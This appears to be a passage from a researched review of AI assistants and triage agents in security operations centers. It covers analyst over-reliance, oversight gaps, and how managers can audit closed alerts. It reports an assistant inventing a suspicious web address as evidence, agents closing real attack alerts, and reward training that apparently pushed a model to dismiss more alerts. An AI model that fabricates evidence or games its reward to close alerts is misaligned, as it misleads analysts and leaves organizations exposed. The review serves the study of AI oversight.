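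The screenshots probably made a difference, although three tickets are a very small baseline and the analysts were also getting used to the tool. A screenshot proves only that a service returned a certain result, not that the agent searched in the right place. One analyst noticed that a screenshot from Microsoft Defender was empty because the Companion had searched only one kind of log, so the lack of results meant very little. To notice this, the analyst had to know where the activity should have appeared.

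### What the analysts changed and what they left alone

Analysts reused at least some of the Companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets, and on 35 they filed it essentially word for word. They were more selective about its verdicts, which the table compares with the ones they filed. A few cells are derived from other counts in the study.

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
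|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed a third of the AI's verdicts, so they were not simply copying them. But they made 34 verdicts less serious and only two more serious, and they removed the recommended action from 34 tickets and never added one. Corrections like these reduce false alarms but do almost nothing to catch an attack the AI missed.

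The university's analysts accepted all 38 of the AI's benign verdicts. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts rejected 16% of the benign ones, a rate at which the university's analysts would have rejected about six. They may have rejected none because all 38 were right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. Even if a reinvestigation found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, because the sample is so small.

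Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that became benign, 15 concerned the same alert. A machine on the network had contacted an address typical of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that lets outsiders reach a machine behind a firewall. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students working on their own projects. Banstola and colleagues argue that the Companion gave uncertain verdicts because it lacked a base rate that the analysts knew. This is plausible, and Organization A's defenders needed the same kind of local knowledge in the CISA test. But 3CX also reasoned from a base rate when it assumed that an alert about its app was another false positive. Knowing that most tunnels are harmless is a good reason to close these alerts quickly, but it doesn't help an analyst recognize one that an intruder set up, whereas asking the machine's owner might.

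In seven cases the Companion called a ticket malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the Companion. The alert had linked to background reading on a known piece of malware, and the Companion reported that malware as present on the machine. In four others, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched an attack pattern. The Companion called the traffic malicious because of who sent it, and the analysts called it benign because nothing had got through, so both labels can be right. A team that counted these four as AI errors would underestimate the tool.

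The Companion did not log which evidence the analysts looked at, so it is impossible to say whether or when they stopped checking. On 51 tickets, though, the final report included an image that the Companion had not captured, so the analyst had probably consulted at least one source directly. On 12 tickets, analysts filled in details that the Companion's searches had failed to find. On 91 tickets, they sent it no message after the opening request. The fastest ticket took 2.2 minutes from loading to closing, including the Companion's own work, which left little time to check anything.

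The Companion also invented evidence at least once. It named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst found out by asking where the address had come from. This is a sign that one analyst stayed vigilant on one ticket, though Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts did so more generally. The researchers recorded no other fabrication in the transcripts, which is reassuring about invented evidence, but a transcript doesn't readily show when the Companion failed to search a log it should have searched.

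They also report that analysts trusted the Companion more when they could shape it. When analysts used standing instructions they had written themselves, the median overlap between the Companion's draft and the final report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. A simpler explanation is that a draft in an analyst's preferred layout needs less editing. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch overlapped with the draft by about 50%, because both described the same incident, so overlap is a rough guide to trust. The estimated time savings of 30–50% are also rough, because they depend on analysts' recollections of how long tickets took by hand.

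### Earned trust or fading scrutiny

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes how defenders' use of an AI assistant, CyberAlly, changed over time. The researchers tested it in war games, not in a working SOC. Attackers tried to disrupt a simulated port by falsifying water-depth readings, tampering with a conveyor belt and derailing an autonomous train, while the defenders worked with CyberAlly through a chat channel. At first the defenders verified all of its output. Later they intervened only when necessary, and by the final scenario CyberAlly was managing most routine work on its own.

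Mohsin and colleagues believe CyberAlly earned this trust by being accurate and giving clear reasons. They report that investigations shrank from three hours to one, false positives fell from 70% to 35%, and misclassifications were rare. But they don't give the number of misclassifications or the share of verdicts that defenders checked at each stage. A filter can also halve false positives by discarding more alerts of every kind, including real ones. A war game is well suited to checking for this because the attackers know what they did. Someone could compare the attackers' records with the alerts CyberAlly archived as benign and count the attacks among them.

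Analysts are often right to check a tool less as it improves. If its error rate falls from 10% to 2%, they have to check five times as many verdicts to find each error. But they may also check less simply because they haven't noticed a mistake lately, and an observer would see the same behavior in both cases. Analysts who intervene "only when necessary" also need some sign that a verdict is wrong, and they don't get one when the tool is confident in its mistake.

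To tell whether analysts are checking the AI less because it is reliable or because they have become less careful, a SOC would need to log how often they check each type of alert and compare that with the AI's error rate for that type. It could estimate the error rates from blind reviews of randomly chosen tickets. If the trust is earned, analysts should cut back mainly on checking the types of alert the AI handles reliably, which is reasonable when time is short, and they should check more again if an update makes the AI worse.

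The SOC could also plant wrong verdicts in the first month and again in the fourth, on alerts where the AI has not improved. If analysts caught 80% of them at first and 50% later, the SOC would need about 40 planted errors in each month to have a good chance of detecting the drop. A SOC with 108 AI-assisted tickets in three months could not do this alone, so several SOCs would have to pool their results.

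Some of the researchers behind the Companion also took part in a study of a company SOC, described in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers spent six months there building tools with the analysts. One tool wrote search queries and another drafted explanations of how an incident had happened. Analysts treated the output as a hypothesis and adopted it if they could inspect it quickly, if it was stable across similar inputs and if it saved more effort than it took to verify. These tests are sensible, but a tool that makes the same mistake every time can still pass the stability test.

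### What analysts ask for

Analysts at the security company eSentire rarely asked GPT-4 for a verdict, which might seem to put them in little danger of over-trusting it. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 of these analysts sent between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts wanted help with a command in 31% of the queries, usually to learn what it did, and help with writing in 22%. They asked for a judgment, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer to get evidence from the AI and make the decision themselves.

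That may be true, but the setup gave analysts little reason to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 ran in a separate browser window with no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data. A model given one command and none of the surrounding activity has little basis for judging whether an attack is under way. GPT-4 could still influence the decision, because its explanations often included the likely intent behind a command and pointed out suspicious behavior. An analyst who asked only what a command did could therefore get something close to a verdict.

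The records offer a little evidence on how analysts react to mistakes. Of 13 analysts who stopped using the model within two months, one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after it refused a request. Nine had shown no frustration. Two longer-term users kept using it after apparent errors. Lasting distrust after an early error, as seen in the experiments on past errors, may therefore be uncommon when people can choose what to use a tool for.

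The study has no data on whether the answers were correct or led to better decisions. CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers led the study, has announced a follow-up that will cover two years of use and include analysts' accounts of their experiences (CSIRO, 2025).

### What practitioners worry about

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations. Conventional tools had worn the practitioners out with false leads, but they now feared missing real attacks, which they expected language models to make them do.

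Participants still reported false leads. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. But when the interviewers presented five risks, including invented information and data leaks, participants rated over-reliance highest. They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, and wrong explanations that sound logical. They also thought that analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI. The same manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, and then to do so "again and again". A few participants admitted that they themselves didn't always verify the output.

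These are perceptions, and mostly predictions. The interviewers had put over-reliance on the list, so its high rating doesn't establish how often it happens.

Most of the interviewees wanted language models to lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, suppose a more cautious setting raises the tool's recall from 80% to 90% but doubles the share of harmless alerts it flags, from 5% to 10%. The tool then catches two more attacks and raises 49 more false alarms. At three minutes per alert, analysts spend about 75 minutes per extra attack found, compared with about twelve hours when they check all the benign verdicts. But precision falls from about 25% to 16%, and if that leads analysts to dismiss two more of the 18 attacks the tool now flags, the team catches no more attacks than before.

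Thurner and colleagues also found that practitioners recommended more safeguards than they used:

| Proposed safeguard | Use in practice |
|---|---|
| Let the model look up the organization's own documents and past incidents | Almost everyone brought it up; one participant used it |
| Train the model further on security data | Nobody had done it |
| Have people review the output | Several described it as standing practice |

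So they relied on human review, the safeguard that over-reliance weakens. One engineer argued that over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made errors. That is true, but a model that rarely makes errors may be harder to supervise than one that often does, because reviewers get used to finding no errors.

### Losing the ability to check

Practice matters because catching an AI's mistakes takes much of the same knowledge as working without the AI. The analyst who questioned the empty Defender screenshot knew which logs should have held the activity. All the Companion's users had worked in the SOC for at least six months, so they had learned triage largely by hand. An analyst who has only reviewed finished drafts may know what a good report looks like but not notice what a draft has left out.

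One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees expected this problem to grow with each generation of analysts and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" Losing that skill matters little because most people manage well without paper maps, but SOC analysts still need their skills as long as employers count on them to catch the AI's errors.

A more accurate AI may not make up for analysts' loss of skill. Suppose 5% of benign verdicts are wrong and analysts miss 46% of those errors, as in Bono's trial. Then 2.3% of benign verdicts are errors that analysts miss. If the AI improves so that only 3% are wrong, but out-of-practice analysts miss 80% of the errors, the figure is 2.4%. The second pair of numbers is invented to illustrate how a SOC could buy a better tool and be no safer. Reviewing the AI's work also gives analysts little practice at catching errors. The Companion's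 heaviest user handled 42 tickets in about three months, and at a 5% error rate would have seen about two wrong drafts.

AI could also make analysts more skilled. The Companion's heaviest user said it took over boring procedural work and left time to go deeper into a ticket, but later also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." In the company SOC that Hahn and colleagues studied, a new recruit began investigations with the AI's analysis to see how to approach them, and thought it could help train others. That may be a good way to learn, provided the recruit later tries some investigations without it. Another analyst there used the tools for "things I don't know", which is understandable, but people are least able to spot mistakes in those cases.

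None of these workplace studies measured whether analysts lost skill. The university's analysts had the Companion for only the last four months of the 14-month study, and the study did not test their work without it. The interviews recorded expectations. A SOC could start by having each analyst work one ticket in ten by hand before seeing the AI's draft. This would keep analysts in practice, and a decline in their results over a year would be an early warning of lost skill.

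The university SOC would be a good place for a controlled experiment. Its student analysts stay for one to two years, so if the SOC keeps the Companion and gives it to newcomers, most of the team will soon have learned the job with it. The managers could randomly assign new students to spend their first six months with or without the Companion, then give both groups the same old tickets, some with no draft and some with a wrong one. Students who started with the Companion might do as well as the others on tickets without a draft but catch fewer of the wrong drafts. That would suggest a habit of accepting drafts, which needs a different remedy than lost skill. If they did worse on both kinds of ticket, they would need more practice at triage.

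## AI agents that close alerts before a person sees them

At the university SOC, a person closed every ticket, even if they checked very little. Other agents close alerts themselves, as Microsoft's does with reported emails it judges harmless. Analysts then see only the alerts the agent leaves open, so the manager who chooses what it may close decides whether to trust its benign verdicts.

The manager decides once, for thousands of alerts, which types the agent may close, usually without reading any of them. The manager mostly has summary figures to go on, such as the number of alerts closed and the length of the queue, and these look just as good when the agent closes an alert about a real attack. A manager over-trusts the agent by letting it close types of alert that it handles badly, and under-trusts it by making analysts review types that it handles well.

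Security chiefs told Thurner and colleagues that they have too many alerts to manage without automation. One chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts. Another asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. It would be hard to hold an analyst responsible for an alert that the model closed before the analyst saw it.

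Some agents learn what to close from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts to close benign alerts automatically. An agent like this could also learn analysts' mistakes. If Organization A trained one on its records, the agent could learn to close alerts like the server alert that staff wrongly filed as a false positive.

### Attacks that disappeared from the queue

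*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested letting a language model close alerts in a simulated company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Conventional software combined suspicious events into alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some information about the people and machines involved. The system closed any alert that the model called benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

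Canale tried two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the newer Gemini 4. The scored period lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. The conventional software had raised alerts about 39 of them, a recall of 0.53.

| | No language model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts closed, of 59 that showed the model an attack | – | 31 | 21 |
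| Attacks left with no alert, of 39 detected | – | 17 | 12 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed between a third and a half of the attack alerts. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale separately counted the attacks that lost all of theirs. With Gemini 4, 12 of the 39 detected attacks no longer appeared in the analysts' queue. Every event the models cited was in the material they received, so checking their citations would not have exposed these mistakes.

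The simulated company had 200 employees and 166 servers and resembled a well-equipped technology firm more than an ordinary SOC's clients. Every system kept full logs, and the software could link a person's accounts and devices across them. Many real SOCs lack this information, and when Canale withheld some of it, flash-lite's recall fell further to 0.21. But the simulation also deliberately included harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as a product launch and a reorganization. The comparison rests on a single run. With only 39 detected attacks, the share that Gemini 4 loses could plausibly be from about 19% to 46%.

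The least realistic feature of the simulation is its high proportion of attacks, which made up more than half of the alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a working SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day but only about 2 to 13 true attacks. Rarer attacks would not necessarily change the share of them that a model closes, but they would make its mistakes much harder to find. About a third of the alerts that Gemini 4 closed in the simulation were real, so a manager who read ten of them would almost certainly have found one. If one alert in 200 were real and the model closed the same shares of real and harmless alerts as it did in the simulation, only about one closed alert in 500 would be an attack.

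### Limits on what the model may close

Canale got much better results after improving the conventional software and restricting the model. Alerts that the software rated as high-risk went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the software detected 127 attacks, 102 of which reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. Whether analysts saw the other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which missed none of them and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

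In three new runs with the same settings, Gemini 4 missed 4 of 23 attacks. A manager who had seen only the first three runs might have concluded that the system was safe. But in those first runs, Gemini 4 had also wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, so the surrounding system protected the company more than the model's judgment did.

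The people who train a model also influence which alerts it closes. Canale trained a small open model with reinforcement learning, in which a model gains or loses points for its answers. The model gained one point for closing a harmless alert and lost one for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a harmless alert. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* points on average and sending it to a person scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. For a company that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 5%.

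Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale suspects that the points encouraged this but could not confirm it. A larger penalty for closing alerts about attacks had mixed results. Still, a manager who buys a trained agent may be accepting someone else's view of how much a missed attack matters.

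### Agents that mistake an empty search for good news

Canale's models mostly received their evidence ready-made, whereas a triage agent usually has to search for it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a test called ALERT-BENCH, in which agents search the logs of a recorded attack before closing or escalating each of 1,247 alerts. The paper tests five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The best design missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts. Its reported scores imply that it escalated only about one of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

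The agents often treated a search that found nothing as a reason to close the alert. The best design dismissed 80% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 28% when they returned something. Organization A's defenders made the same mistake when they could not find out who owned their server. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though a person might never look at a closed alert again.

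The researchers then built an improved agent, AIDA, with three main parts. One investigates and gives a verdict, another challenges it using only the collected evidence, and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it finds a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly. Missed attack alerts fell from 91 to 7, while needless escalations rose from about 1 to 12. Most SOCs would accept about 11 more false alarms to catch 84 more attack alerts.

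In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating part caught 50 by itself, as many as the full system, so the debate between the parts was probably not the main reason for the improvement. The other two parts reduced needless escalations from five to one. Much of the improvement may come from the investigating part's instructions to treat closing an alert as the riskier choice and to try other searches when the first ones found nothing.

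ALERT-BENCH is also easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule had fired on anything harmless in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and caused no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. The agents could not have known this, and the shortcut would fail on a busy public website, where ordinary visitors often cause such errors. But the result is little evidence of how well the agents catch quieter attacks. There were only two alerts about an intruder gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one. It did well on a second recording with more varied attacks, catching 19 of 20 with two needless escalations.

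### Asking a second AI to check the first

One person Thurner and colleagues interviewed described a setup in which one agent points out another's mistakes. Its value as a possible, less expensive replacement for human review depends on what information the second agent is given.

Two of the ALERT-BENCH designs reviewed their own verdicts, and the reviews introduced more errors than they fixed. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, while the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

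A separate model may rely too heavily on the first one's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in code auditing, where language models looked for security flaws using notes from another program. Some notes gave false assurances that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others gave false warnings that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

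The models tended to investigate warnings but accept assurances. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. But when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. Adding this step to the audit raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained only six points, which was not statistically significant. Models that flagged nearly all code as flawed were harder to mislead.

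The notes were about code rather than alerts, so the size of the effect may differ in a SOC. The pattern still resembles Bono's phishing trial, where wrong benign verdicts seemed to mislead people more than wrong malicious ones. If a second agent reads the first agent's mistaken conclusion that an alert is harmless, it may repeat the error and give the manager a second verdict that isn't independent of the first.

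Hiding the first verdict would help, but two agents can still miss the same attack. All five designs in ALERT-BENCH missed the same 26 attack alerts. Their miss rates suggest that all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts if their errors had been independent. The designs shared one underlying model, so agents built on different models might overlap less. But agents that search the same incomplete logs will share some blind spots whatever model they use.

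### Speed is a better argument for isolating than for closing

A fast intrusion may not leave time for human review. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to speed up their intrusions. CISA advises organizations to name people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" without waiting, much as Organization B's analysts could isolate workstations.

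The FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01* goes further and recommends deciding in advance which actions should run automatically. Because automatic actions can interrupt legitimate work, it suggests starting with narrow, reversible ones. It also cites a security firm's finding that data theft began within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of its cases. An approval that takes an hour would use up most of that time.

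Canale compared automatic containment with human review in the simulation. The automatic system contained 17 attacks, with a median time of 8.9 minutes. Human review of every alert contained 32, with a median of 28.7 minutes, almost exactly the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. By then, human review had contained about 16 attacks and the automatic system between 9 and 17, so automation did not clearly stop more attacks before an average intruder would have moved to other systems. It did reduce the number of human reviews from 76 a day to 6. A company could let the system contain the clearest cases immediately and have people review the rest.

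The case for closing alerts automatically is less direct, because closing a harmless alert in two seconds helps stop an intruder only by letting analysts reach the real alerts sooner. If an agent correctly removes eight of the nine alerts ahead of a real one, an analyst gets to it after three minutes instead of 27. The agent could achieve the same by moving those eight to the end of the queue. In a SOC that never reaches the end, this amounts to closing them, but an analyst could still check them on a quiet night.

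Wrongly closed alerts are also harder to notice than other mistakes. About 2 of the 16 actions that Canale's automatic system took each day hit harmless activity. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, its owner will call to complain. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that an accidentally locked account was no big deal, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. A manager was more worried about isolating an important server, which would disrupt the business. In either case somebody notices, and the manager learns something about the agent. Nobody calls about a wrongly closed alert, and the company may discover the attack weeks later without ever connecting it to that alert.

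Some designs guard more carefully against wrong actions than against wrongly dismissed alerts. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed system for SOCs, a person must approve any irreversible action. The system also sends its most uncertain decisions to a person, but it files less important alerts in an archive where human review is optional. The caution about actions is understandable because a wrong shutdown does immediate damage, but if an intruder steals data because the system archived an alert, the theft is also irreversible.

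### Checking what the agent has closed

A manager can have analysts review a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose Gemini 4 closes about a third of attack alerts in a SOC where one alert in 200 is a real attack, so that one closed alert in 500 is a real attack. The chance that a sample of 100 closed alerts contains at least one attack is 1 − (499/500)^100, or about 18%. About four times out of five, the manager would find no attacks in the sample, even though the agent was closing a third of attack alerts.

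Planting test attacks is much more efficient for finding such an agent.

| Check | Chance of finding at least one wrong closure |
|---|---|
| Review 100 random closed alerts, recognizing every attack | 18% |
| The same, but reviewers miss 46% of attacks | 10% |
| Review 1,500 random closed alerts, recognizing every attack | 95% |
| Plant 10 test attacks | 99% |

The second row uses the miss rate from Bono's trial, so it applies to reviewers who can see the agent's verdict. Reviewing 1,500 alerts at three minutes each would take 75 hours. If one alert in 10,000 were real, only about one closed alert in 25,000 would be real, and a sample of 100 closed alerts would almost never include one.

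Random review is more useful when a manager concentrates it on doubtful types of alert. If 3% of closures of unfamiliar sign-in alerts are wrong, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Random samples can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Test attacks have the opposite weakness, because the people who plant them mostly use methods they already know. Before reinforcement learning, Canale's small model closed 11% of alerts about familiar types of attack and 36% of those about unfamiliar types. A manager who tested it only with familiar types would have trusted it too much. Even if an agent escalates all 50 planted attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. It makes sense to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model, and *SENTINEL-RL* requires each update to pass a recall test before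 anyone uses it.

Agents can also return a third verdict, "uncertain", which sends the alert to a person. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four language models this choice in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Each model ran 100 investigations of half an hour of logs from a web server under attack, and another 100 of a quiet half hour from the same server. No model called the attack benign in more than 4% of its runs. On the quiet logs, however, the share of uncertain verdicts ranged from 10% for Claude 3 Haiku to 100% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it would not have closed any alerts. The study tested only one attack scenario, so the low miss rates may not hold for others.

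Even the lowest of those rates could leave a large SOC with more alerts than its analysts can review. If an agent marked 10% of 24,000 daily alerts as uncertain, analysts would have 2,400 to review. At three minutes each, that is 120 hours of work, or 15 eight-hour shifts, every day.

An "uncertain" option also fails if the agent's wrong answers come with high confidence scores. Canale's small model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a confidence limit could not separate right answers from wrong ones. A manager can instead set conditions that do not depend on the agent's confidence score. For example, an alert could go to a person whenever the agent's searches return nothing or the alert concerns a server that can install software on other machines.

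Closing an alert need not be final, either. In Canale's first three runs with the restricted system, every detected attack that had a closed alert also had one that stayed open. When a new alert about a machine arrives, a SOC could reopen the ones the agent recently closed for that machine, so that an analyst would see them together. An early mistake might then last only until the next alert, provided the intruder triggers one and the agent doesn't close it too.
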